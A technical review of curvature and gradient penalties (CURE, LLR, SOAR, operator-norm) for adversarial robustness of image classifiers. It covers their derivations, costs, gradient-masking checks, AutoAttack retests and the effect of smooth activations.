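Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the sign of the gradient because they test against ℓ∞ attacks, but the gradient itself gave almost identical results. To check that one direction was enough, they estimated the Frobenius norm of H with 100 random probes during training. This norm fell along with ‖Hz‖, although they penalised only ‖Hz‖.

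Fine-tuning starts from a network that already classifies well and lasts 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. The step h rises from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then stays there. This also phases in the penalty, because the formula does not divide by h², so the penalty for a given curvature grows with the square of the step. At h = 0.3, the penalty is only 4% of its final value for the same curvature. The strength γ is 4 for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and 8 for a wider network.

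Computing the two gradients takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack in adversarial training. The saving in total computation is smaller, because updating the weights requires differentiating through the gradients, which researchers call double backpropagation.

It is less clear how far from the image CURE measures the gradient. According to the paper, pixel values run from 0 to 255. Since z has length 1, a step of h = 1.5 then moves each pixel by only 0.027 grey levels (steps on that scale), while the attacks used to test CURE move each pixel by up to 8. If the network instead took pixel values between 0 and 1, the same h would correspond to 6.9 grey levels, which would fit better with the paper's stated aim of measuring how the gradient changes over a larger neighbourhood.

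Squaring removes the sign of the curvature, so CURE's penalty discourages a loss that levels off as much as one that steepens, although only steepening helps an attacker.

### Why a finite step can detect a kink

If a loss with one input follows a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 below zero and slope 1 above it, the second derivative at the input −0.1 is zero, and so is an exact Hessian-vector product. A step of 0.5 uphill reaches 0.4, where the slope is 1, so CURE's penalty is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. A step of 0.05 would reach only −0.05, where the slope is still 0.1, so the penalty would be zero.

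Training can reduce the penalty of 0.81 by bringing the two slopes closer together. But the penalty is 0.81 wherever the kink lies between −0.1 and 0.4, so its derivative with respect to the kink's position is zero and training gets no signal to move the kink away from the input.

### Penalizing the most curved direction

Mustafa and colleagues question whether the gradient direction is close enough to the direction of largest curvature. On an undefended MNIST network, they compared the curvature along the gradient with the largest curvature in any direction. The curvature along the gradient was most often lower by about 5, and for some images by far more. However, they measured the curvature of the margin, whereas CURE uses the curvature of the loss. Cross-entropy adds curvature, which lies entirely along the gradient when there are two classes. The gradient is therefore probably a better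 guide to the curvature of the loss than their results suggest.

Their own penalty comes from a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For a margin m and any radius R, that distance is at least the smaller of R and

m(x)/(‖∇m(x)‖ + ½R·K),

where K is the largest curvature within R of the input. With m = 3, ‖∇m‖ = 2 and K = 8, the best choice of R gives 0.65, the same as the closed-form radius for these values in the section on curvature bounds. The difference is that K only has to hold inside the ball.

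Cross-entropy already pushes the margin up, so the penalty acts on the denominator. It replaces K with the curvature at x and adds up the terms for all rival classes:

a·Σⱼ (‖∇mⱼ(x)‖ + b‖Hⱼ(x)‖).

Here mⱼ is the margin over class j, Hⱼ is its Hessian, and a and b are coefficients. To find ‖Hⱼ‖, the program starts from a random vector v for each rival class and takes ten steps that increase ‖Hⱼv‖, rescaling v to length 1 after each. For ℓ2 attacks, ‖Hⱼ‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of Hⱼ, and this search is a form of power iteration. By Danskin's theorem, the program can then hold the final v fixed while differentiating with respect to the network's weights, instead of differentiating through the search.

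With ten classes, the search takes 90 steps per image and each step needs second derivatives, so the method requires much more computation than CURE. Mustafa and colleagues tested it only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They also had to replace ReLU with a smooth activation, because the penalty is computed only at x and so can't account for kinks. Replacing K with the curvature at x is safe only if the margin is close to quadratic throughout the ball.

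They also criticize Singla and Feizi's penalty on the global limit. In their MNIST test, a few images had far higher curvature than the rest, so any limit that covers every input is much too high for most of them. This is a reasonable objection for training, though only the global limit can support a certificate.

### Penalizing the worst point in the ball

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, avoid second derivatives in the definition of their penalty. They measure how far the loss departs from its tangent plane anywhere within the perturbation budget:

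Γ(x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Adding and subtracting the linear prediction δᵀ∇ℓ(x) shows that no allowed perturbation can change the loss by more than |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + Γ(x). The local linearity regularizer (LLR) penalizes both terms, so the training objective is

ℓ(x) + a·Γ(x) + b·|δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest departure.

In the leaky ReLU example with a budget of 0.5, the loss departs most from its tangent at 0.4. It has risen by 0.41 there, while the tangent predicts a rise of 0.05, so Γ is 0.36. Moving the kink from 0 to 0.1 lowers Γ to 0.27. LLR therefore favours moving the kink away from the input, which CURE's penalty does not. LLR also penalises a kink less when it is near the edge of the ball, where it can change the loss only slightly.

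The program searches for δ* using PGD, much as an attacker would for the highest loss. Apart from its sign, the gradient of the departure with respect to δ is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x), the same difference that CURE penalizes. This gradient is zero at δ = 0, so the search has to start from a random point. Qin and colleagues used 10 or 15 steps on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, but only 2 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Like CURE, LLR phases in its penalty, with ε growing from zero to its full value over the first 15 to 20 epochs.

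On ImageNet, training with LLR took 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU v3 cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training with 30 attack steps. LLR was only about five times faster despite using a fifteenth as many search steps, because the search accounts for only part of the training time. Adversarial training with two steps would also be fast, but Qin and colleagues found that it made the loss around the images jagged and hid adversarial examples from weak attacks, whereas the loss stayed smooth with two steps of LLR.

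For cross-entropy, penalising Γ also limits the slope. Qin and colleagues prove that |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| is at most √(2(Γ + e)/p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. With p = 0.9, Γ = 0.1 and a negligible e, the linear term is at most about 0.47. The bound holds because cross-entropy curves upward when the scores change quickly, so a network with a steep loss can't also have a very small Γ. In practice, the separate slope term still helped, more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

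In 2024, Rocamora and colleagues designed ELLE, a related method that needs less computation, for one-step adversarial training. According to *SORA* (2026), ELLE picks two random points near the image and a third at random on the line between them. It then compares the loss at the third point with the value interpolated from the losses at the other two, which takes three forward passes and no input gradient.

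### Penalizing a bound on the attacked loss

CURE leaves the gradient alone and penalizes only how it changes. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, instead combine slope and curvature in a single bound on the loss under attack. They put the Hessian H and the gradient g into one larger matrix:

M = [H, g; gᵀ, 1].

If δ′ is the perturbation δ with an extra entry of 1 at the end, then ½δ′ᵀMδ′ − ½ is exactly the rise in loss that the quadratic model predicts. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, δ′ has a squared length of at most dε² + 1, where d is the number of input values. The predicted rise is therefore at most

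½(dε² + 1)·‖M‖ − ½,

where ‖M‖ is the spectral norm. Ma and colleagues replace it with the Frobenius norm, which is at least as large, and estimate that with a random probe z. The length of Mz needs one gradient and one Hessian-vector product, for which they use a finite difference with h = 0.01.

The paper's derivation wrongly equates the Frobenius norm with the average length of Mz. The norm is the square root of the average *squared* length, which is usually larger, so the paper's formula can give a value too low to be a bound. For one input with g = 1, H = 1 and ε = 1, the quadratic model can rise by 1.5, while the formula gives 1.10. The average length is never more than about 20% too small, so the mistake affects the penalty's strength more than its form.

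The corrected bound is often loose. For a flat loss on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it still allows a rise of 1.5, because of the 1 in the corner of M and because the ball enclosing the box of allowed perturbations is much larger than the box. Separate bounds on the slope and the curvature would give zero in that case. Ma and colleagues preferred the combined form because separate bounds allow for an attacker moving in the steepest direction and the most curved direction at once. But using the Frobenius norm removes that advantage, since the corrected combined bound is never smaller than the sum of the separate ones.

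A more serious problem is that a network can lower the penalty during training by becoming extremely confident, because confidence flattens cross-entropy, as the section on small gradients explained. When Ma and colleagues applied the penalty at the original images, average confidence rose to 99.99%, and the network withstood PGD but almost completely failed against attacks transferred from another network. They mostly solved this by first using a one-step attack to move each image to a point where the network was less confident, with half the budget for the move and half for the penalty. SOAR also takes the ordinary loss at the moved point, so it is partly a form of adversarial training.

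One probe per image was enough in their tests. At the end of training, the average regularized loss was 1.57 with one probe and 1.56 with 100. Training still needed careful setup. They started from a trained network, clipped the penalty and removed the batch normalization layers, because networks with those layers gained no meaningful robustness from the method.

### Direction, distance and cost

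The methods differ in which changes they penalise and how far from the training image they measure them. All four also require double backpropagation, which the last column does not include.

| Method | What it penalizes | Where it looks | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Change in the gradient along one direction | A distance h from x | Two input gradients |
| Operator norm | Slope, and curvature in the most curved direction | At x | Ten search steps per rival class |
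| LLR | Largest departure from the tangent plane, and slope | Anywhere within the budget | 2 to 15 search steps |
| SOAR | Slope and curvature in all directions | Around a one-step adversarial example | A one-step attack and two input gradients |

Distance may matter more than the choice of curvature measure. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an image can move before a linear approximation of the network fails. The study used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and seven image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features. The approximation counted as failing when the actual change in the features differed in size from the predicted change by more than 10%, or when the cosine between the two changes fell below 0.9.

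In random directions, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. For most encoders this is less than the error from rounding pixel values to whole numbers. In the direction the features were most sensitive to, the prediction failed below 0.1 grey levels for at least 90% of images. A standard CIFAR-10 attack moves each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, while SOAR's finite difference covers about 0.05.

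This favours LLR's approach of searching the whole ball, at least early in training. A derivative taken at the image describes only a very small neighbourhood, so an ordinary network's loss could have low curvature there and still curve sharply elsewhere in the ball. The evidence is indirect, because Szymkowiak and colleagues measured features and not the loss. A successful penalty should also extend the range over which the linear prediction holds, so the advantage of searching the ball may shrink as training proceeds.

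Their results also show that the direction of bending varies. In random directions the features first moved further than predicted and then less far, but in the most sensitive direction their movement fell short of the prediction from the start. Some of the curvature that CURE and the operator-norm penalty suppress may therefore be harmless levelling off.

### Penalties from 2025 and 2026

In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) penalises third and fourth derivatives as well as second ones. The method comes from a new measure, the curvature rate, which is how quickly the size of a function's derivatives grows from one order to the next. A low rate alone does not make a network robust. For example, sin(x) and 100·sin(x) have the same rate, but the second is 100 times as steep. However, the penalty acts on the size of the derivatives, so it does limit bending.

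Poschl tested the penalty on Two Moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, after mislabelling 30% of the training data. The strongest penalty reduced the curvature rate by 41% and raised the test error only from 32.25% to 32.47%. On MNIST, accuracy stayed at about 97.8% while the network's confidence came closer to its accuracy. With 20% of MNIST labels wrong, penalising only the second to fourth derivatives left accuracy at 95.3%, compared with 89.4% for a penalty on the gradient alone with the same nominal weight. Poschl ran no adversarial attacks, so the effect on robustness is unknown.

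*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses the Hessian of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores rather than the pixels. If pᵢ is the probability of class i, the absolute values of the entries in row i add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is at most ½, so no eigenvalue exceeds ½ for any network or image. If an attack changes the scores by a vector Δ, the loss therefore rises by at most the linear term plus ¼‖Δ‖². The bound can be computed without estimating the input Hessian, but it does not limit Δ, which depends on how steeply the scores change with the pixels and how that slope varies.

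Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer to avoid explicit penalties because of the computation they require. They rely instead on the training dynamics described in the first section and on replacing ReLU with a smoother activation, which reduces input curvature without adding a term to the loss.

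## Do curvature penalties make networks harder to fool?

Curvature penalties make networks harder to fool, but how much depends on the penalty and on the attack used to measure it. On CIFAR-10, the gains from CURE and LLR largely survived stronger attacks than those first used to test them. SOAR's gain initially looked the largest but mostly disappeared under stronger attacks. The operator-norm penalty has only preliminary results on two small datasets.

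### The first results

The table compares the penalties with adversarial training. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on unperturbed images, then accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack. SVHN is a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

| Penalty | Dataset and network | Budget | Attack | With the penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 81.2%, 36.3% | 79.4%, 43.7% |
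| CURE | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28×10 | 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 83.1%, 41.4% | 87.3%, 45.8% |
| CURE | SVHN, ResNet-18 | 12/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 91.1%, 28.4% | 93%, 33% |
| LLR | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-8 | 8/255 | Multi-targeted | 86.83%, 51.13% | 85.11%, 48.79% |
| LLR | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-8 | 8/255 | Multi-targeted | 86.28%, 52.81% | 85.27%, 49.79% |
| LLR | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 4/255 | Untargeted | 72.7%, 47.0% | 69.2%, 39.7% |
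| LLR | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 16/255 | Untargeted | 51.2%, 6.1% | 64.1%, 6.3% |
| SOAR | CIFAR-10, ResNet-10 | 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 87.95%, 56.06% | 80.64%, 42.86% |

In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests of CURE, PGD reduced the accuracy of both undefended CIFAR-10 networks to 0.0% and that of the undefended SVHN network to 0.9%. CURE achieved between 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The researchers suggest that the shortfall may be due to higher-order effects of adversarial training that a curvature penalty misses, or to a poor choice of γ and h.

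LLR did better than adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 only under the strongest attack. Qin and colleagues used an untargeted attack, which raises the score of whichever wrong class scores highest at the time, and a multi-targeted attack, which tries each wrong class separately and succeeds if any attempt works. Under the untargeted attack, the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-8 was slightly more accurate than the LLR one, at 53.96% against 52.99%. The multi-targeted attack lowered its accuracy by another 5.2 percentage points and LLR's by only 1.9, which put LLR ahead.

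On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues tested only the first 1,000 test images. At that sample size, a robust accuracy near 40% or 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so LLR's lead of 7.3 points at 4/255 is unlikely to be due to chance. They left out the multi-targeted attack because looping over 1,000 classes could take days on 50 GPUs. At 16/255 both methods failed, and LLR's ordinary accuracy was 13 points below that of adversarial training. They doubt that perturbations this large make sense for ImageNet, since the attacked images visibly contained parts of objects from other classes.

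SOAR had the most striking result. Ma and colleagues reported robust accuracy 13 percentage points higher than with adversarial training on the same small network, and ordinary accuracy 7 points higher. On SVHN, SOAR kept 58.99% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 48.90% for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes the difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its attacked copy. Ordinary adversarial training did no better than random weights on this network and dataset.

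Mustafa and colleagues tested the operator-norm penalty on a seven-layer convolutional network. They ran two PGD attacks, each with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, and kept the worse result. They plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, which goes beyond 4 and so must be an ℓ2 distance. On MNIST, the operator-norm penalty, a gradient penalty and adversarial training all worked well up to a budget of about 4, and beyond that the operator-norm penalty did best. On Fashion-MNIST, it did better than the gradient penalty but worse than adversarial training up to a budget of 4.

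### How gradient masking works

All of these figures depend on the attack finding adversarial examples where they exist. If the network still classifies an image correctly after PGD, either no adversarial example lies within the allowed perturbation size or the gradients directed the attack away from one. The second case is called gradient masking, and it can arise in two ways.

One is that the gradient vanishes. If zᵢ is the score of class i, pᵢ its probability and y the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy is

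∇ℓ = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the network is almost certain of the right answer, 1 − p_y and every pᵢ in the sum are close to zero, and so is the whole gradient. A tiny gradient alone doesn't stop PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, which uses only the sign. But with two classes and a large margin m, 1 − p_y is about e⁻ᵐ, and in 32-bit arithmetic p_y rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 17. The computed gradient is then zero and has no sign to follow.

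The gradient can also be large but change direction over very short distances, so that each attack step overshoots the slope it was following. The jagged networks that Qin and colleagues got from adversarial training with one or two PGD steps classified about 84% of unperturbed test images correctly, but none under the multi-targeted attack. Training with four steps gave a robust accuracy of 45.91%. LLR avoided the problem with two search steps and no slope term, reaching 44.50%.

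A gradient penalty may mask adversarial examples, hiding them from gradient-based attacks without removing them, because it reduces the quantity those attacks rely on. Training can lower CURE's penalty either by making the loss smoother around an image x or by making the network so confident that the gradients at x and x + hz both vanish. The cross-entropy term also rewards confidence. LLR's penalty is harder to lower in the second way, because an adversarial example anywhere in the ball makes the loss depart from its tangent plane. But LLR finds the largest departure with a gradient-based search, which masking could in principle mislead too.

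The early version of SOAR that computed the penalty at the original images showed the first kind of masking. Its accuracy was 91.73% on unperturbed images and 89.24% under PGD, but only 2.86% under a transfer attack, which uses adversarial images made for a separate, undefended network.

### CURE's own checks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked their WideResNet for masking in two ways. First, they gave PGD more steps. Accuracy was 41.4% with 20 steps and 41.1% with both 40 and 100. If a jagged loss had been hindering the attack, the extra steps would probably have lowered accuracy more.

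Then they used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients from the network because it estimates slopes from differences between the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. If CURE had hidden adversarial examples from PGD, SPSA should have found some of them and left accuracy lower than PGD did, but accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%. The two attacks also reached similar score differences on a batch of 1,000 images, although SPSA found a stronger perturbation for a few.

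These results make severe masking unlikely, but SOAR's final version passed much the same checks and still proved weak against an attack with a different loss function. With 1,000 PGD steps instead of 20, SOAR's accuracy fell only from 56.06% to 54.69%. Under SimBA, a gradient-free attack, its accuracy was 68.57%, compared with 47.27% for adversarial training. Under a transfer attack, it was 79.25%, compared with 77.19% for adversarial training.

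### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because so many defences had failed after publication. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it withstands them all:

- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far
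- the same method with a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores.

The second attack's loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its untargeted form subtracts the highest other score from the correct class's score, divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. For scores of 10, 7 and 2, with the first class correct, DLR is −3/8. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves DLR unchanged, while cross-entropy falls from 0.049 to a value the computer rounds to zero. High confidence alone therefore can't make the gradient of DLR vanish. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's test, trained with a method unrelated to curvature, was 79.67% accurate under the cross-entropy attack and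 41.16% under the targeted DLR attack. Dividing its scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective against it.

The next table gives the results for the curvature penalties on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and Hein tested the first four networks, and Ma and colleagues tested the last two with AutoAttack's components.

| Network | Unperturbed | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | Square Attack | All four |
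|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.65% | 33.70% | 43.46% | 33.70% |
| CURE, WideResNet | 83.11% | 41.72% | 38.50% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| LLR, WideResNet | 86.28% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| SOAR, ResNet-10 | 87.95% | 53.40% | 18.25% | 35.94% | at most 18.25% |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-10 | 80.64% | 41.57% | 38.99% | 47.84% | at most 38.99% |

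CURE kept most of its gain under AutoAttack, which lowered the reported accuracy by 2.6 points on ResNet-18 and 2.9 on the WideResNet. The cross-entropy attack reproduced the original WideResNet figure almost exactly, so the drop came from changing the attack's objective, and more PGD steps could not have revealed it. An untargeted DLR attack left accuracy at 40.29%, and targeting particular classes lowered it by another 1.8 points. The gradient-free Square Attack was less effective than both gradient attacks, as expected if the gradients are informative. The WideResNet trailed adversarial training by 5.5 points, up from 4.4.

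LLR kept its full gain in robustness under AutoAttack. Of the 49 non-random networks that Croce and Hein tested, it was the only one whose accuracy was not lower than originally reported; it was 0.03 points higher. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 of the others. LLR's result held partly because Qin and colleagues had already tested it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. Its accuracy of 52.84% was nearly nine points above that of the standard adversarially trained network and about level with that of TRADES, which scored 53.08% at a marginally smaller perturbation budget.

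Croce and Hein didn't retest LLR's ImageNet network. On the one adversarially trained ImageNet network they attacked at 4/255, switching from the untargeted to the targeted DLR attack lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 27.7%. LLR's 47% comes from untargeted attacks, so it may also be a few points too high. LLR could still be ahead of adversarial training, since targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered adversarial training's accuracy more than LLR's.

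SOAR went from being more robust than adversarial training to being much less robust. Its robust accuracy is at most 18.25%, less than half that of adversarial training under the same attack. Square Attack also found many more adversarial examples than the cross-entropy attack did, a clear sign of gradient masking. The drop was larger under an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, where SOAR's accuracy fell from 56.89% under PGD to 0.97% under the targeted DLR attack, while adversarial training's fell from 28.09% to 22.00%.

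Ma and colleagues reported these results themselves and offered three explanations: SOAR may have adapted to cross-entropy attacks in particular, it may partly mask gradients, and its quadratic approximation may be too inaccurate at this budget. The first two are hard to separate. The final network had an average confidence of 97.71% on test images, compared with 98.11% for an undefended network and 70.33% for the adversarially trained one. The third explanation has some support. At a budget of 4/255, SOAR kept 52.64% accuracy under the targeted DLR attack and adversarial training kept 60.11%, a much smaller gap.

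They also argue that SOAR isn't a failed defence, because a network that relied entirely on masking would have 0% accuracy against attacks that don't use gradients. That is a fair point, since an undefended network keeps almost no accuracy at 8/255. But their first-order version, which penalizes only the size of the gradient, kept 27.56% under the targeted DLR attack. The second-order term made the measured robustness worse at this budget, although the first-order network's advantage came with an ordinary accuracy of only 65.84%. At 4/255 SOAR did better, with 52.64% compared with 46.91% for the first-order version.

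Mustafa and colleagues used two losses in their attacks, cross-entropy and a difference of scores, which guards against the problem that SOAR had. But both attacks follow gradients. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did at least as well as every gradient-based attack on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein attacked under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The operator-norm results on MNIST would be more convincing with a gradient-free test of this kind.

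### Unequal comparisons

The published comparison between CURE and adversarial training used networks trained under different conditions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the adversarial training figures from other papers, which trained their networks from scratch, whereas CURE fine-tuned a network that already classified well. They also thought they might not have tuned γ and h enough.

Qin and colleagues provide a better comparison. They retrained both methods on the same WideResNet, with softplus in place of ReLU and a different learning rate schedule, and used the multi-targeted attack throughout.

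| Version | CURE | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published networks | 37.57% | 44.54% | 7.0 points |
| Retrained on one architecture | 45.43% | 48.79% | 3.4 points |

Retraining improved CURE by almost eight points, more than the gap between the two methods in either row. Qin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the learning rate schedule. Their retrained CURE network had slightly higher robust accuracy than the published adversarially trained one, but adversarial training stayed ahead when both methods were trained the same way. A difference of a few points between penalties from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one penalty is better.

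Ma and colleagues could not reproduce CURE's results with either the public code or their own, and they cite another group that failed to reproduce LLR. Croce and Hein's retests show that the original trained networks are robust, but not that others can easily train similarly robust ones.

Ma and colleagues' comparison favoured SOAR in one respect. Batch normalization stops SOAR's penalty from working, so they removed those layers from every ResNet in the test, including the ones trained with rival methods. They also trained SOAR for 200 epochs starting from a network that had already completed 200 epochs of ordinary training. Adversarial training does better on large networks, but they report no robustness results for SOAR on them because such networks are hard to train without batch normalization.

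Mustafa and colleagues treated the methods most evenly. They chose the settings for all three by grid search. Among settings that met the same minimum accuracy on unperturbed images, they picked those with the highest total robust accuracy at budgets of 3 and 4. However, the operator-norm penalty's clearest lead on MNIST is at budgets above 4, which they did not use to choose the settings.

### Cost and benefit

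The original case for these penalties was mainly that they needed less computation than adversarial training. CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training with about a fifth as many input gradients per image. By 2020, however, there was an alternative that needed less computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter had found a way to do adversarial training with one-step attacks, and their 18-layer network had an accuracy of 43.21% under AutoAttack and 83.34% on unperturbed images. CURE's network of the same depth had 33.70% and 80.41%. One-step training also avoids differentiating through a gradient, though it can fail abruptly.

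That extra differentiation can cancel the time saved by using fewer gradients. SOAR needs three forward and four backward passes for each batch, compared with eleven of each for ten-step adversarial training. Yet when Ma and colleagues timed both on a WideResNet, an epoch took 26.5 minutes with SOAR and 19 with adversarial training. They thought a faster implementation was possible. Only better robustness could justify the operator-norm penalty, which takes 90 search steps per image, and so far the evidence of better robustness comes from small networks and simple images.

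The evidence is strongest for LLR. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, it was more accurate than 30-step adversarial training on both clean and attacked images, and it trained in about a fifth of the time. But at 16/255, LLR needed ten search steps and was still less accurate on clean images and no more robust than adversarial training.

### Where robust accuracy stands now

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain a public ranking of networks based on AutoAttack and any stronger attacks that other researchers submit. To keep the test reliable, they accept only networks that generally have nonzero input gradients, use no randomness and run no optimization loop when classifying. In a 2024 version of the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255, LLR was 65th and CURE 83rd of 95 entries, with an undefended network last.

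The leading network in the collection that accompanies the ranking, a 2024 WideResNet by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. Brau and colleagues' 2026 tutorial still gives 74% as the highest reported robust accuracy, which is 21 points above LLR and 35 above CURE's WideResNet.

Much of this progress came from larger networks and more training data, so it doesn't show that curvature penalties are useless. With adversarial training on 100 million generated images, even an 18-layer network can reach 58.50%, about 25 points more than CURE's ResNet-18. These figures don't show how much LLR would gain from the same data. None of the titles of the ten leading entries mentions curvature or local linearity, and several refer to adversarial training, generated data or architecture. But Croce and colleagues list titles and architectures rather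 than loss functions, so a method could include such a penalty without mentioning it in the title.

### Other architectures and other kinds of change

The results for all four penalties come from convolutional image classifiers under worst-case attacks. Vision transformers can also become robust to these attacks, and the best one in the RobustBench collection keeps 57.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But it was trained with a recipe designed for transformers, so its result doesn't show whether a curvature penalty would help. The method would have to change for language models, because text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. A penalty could act on the vectors that represent the tokens, but an attacker who can only replace words cannot reach most points near those vectors.

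For random noise, the quadratic model from the section on small gradients predicts a much smaller benefit. Suppose the loss of a CIFAR-10 image has a curvature of 10 in one input direction and zero in the other 3,071. A perturbation of length 1 along the curved direction adds 5 to the loss through curvature. In a random direction, a perturbation of the same length adds 0.0016 on average, and the slope term averages to zero. Noise would have to be about 55 times as long to have the same average effect. Removing this curvature would therefore hardly help against noise of ordinary size, although it would help greatly against an attacker.

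Weather and camera faults change many pixels in a coordinated way and by much more than 8/255. Croce and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with three robust ones from their ranking on 1,000 images with severe artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the robust ones 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across the standard set of corruptions. The robust networks were not trained with CURE, LLR or SOAR, but they show that a network can be robust within a small ℓ∞ budget and still lose much of its accuracy under an ordinary change in the image.

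## What changes when the network is smooth by construction?

Gradient penalties have a poor reputation largely because of results on ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps at every boundary between linear regions. Many newer image classifiers use smooth activations, such as GELU, which multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and SiLU (also called Swish), which multiplies t by the sigmoid of t. Both resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. On networks with smooth activations, penalizing only the size of the gradient can give most of the robustness of adversarial training.

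### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

The strongest evidence comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin transformer, an image classifier that uses GELU, on unperturbed ImageNet photographs with the objective

0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

where ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes and ε is 4/255. The product ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ is the rise in loss that FGSM would cause if the gradient stayed constant. The penalty therefore matches an ℓ∞ attacker but has no term for curvature. The table gives accuracy on unperturbed images and under AutoAttack at three budgets.

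| Training | Unperturbed | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 s |
| Adversarial, 3 PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 s |

At 4/255, the gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time. The gap grows from 0.4 points at the smallest budget to 4.5 at the largest, as one would expect if the gradient at the image is less informative about points further away. Adversarial training used only attacks of size 4/255, so it might do better at the small budgets if it also trained on them. Increasing the weight of the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by about 1.5 points.

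Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. AutoAttack already includes the targeted and gradient-free attacks that exposed SOAR, and doubling the number of steps in its gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. The penalized network had 63.59% accuracy on attack images made for the adversarially trained network, well above its 54% accuracy when PGD attacked it directly.

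On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, an 18-layer network with the penalty kept 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training. On unperturbed images, it was eight points more accurate than the adversarially trained network. The 39.60% is also higher than CURE's result on a network of the same depth, but the training recipes differ too much for a fair comparison.

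### The same network with and without ReLU

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then tested whether the activation was responsible by replacing every ReLU in a trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU. The swap reduced accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned the GELU, SiLU and original ReLU versions for three epochs each. They then trained copies of all three for another 50 epochs, with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training.

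| Training | Activation | Unperturbed | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

A smooth activation improved adversarial training by one or two points and the gradient penalty by 23 or 24. With GELU, the two methods were less than three points apart.

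### Better gradients or easier training?

There are two plausible reasons for this difference. A smooth network's gradient may better predict the loss nearby, so that flattening the loss at an image also flattens it around the image. Or smoothness may help only by making it possible to train the network with the penalty.

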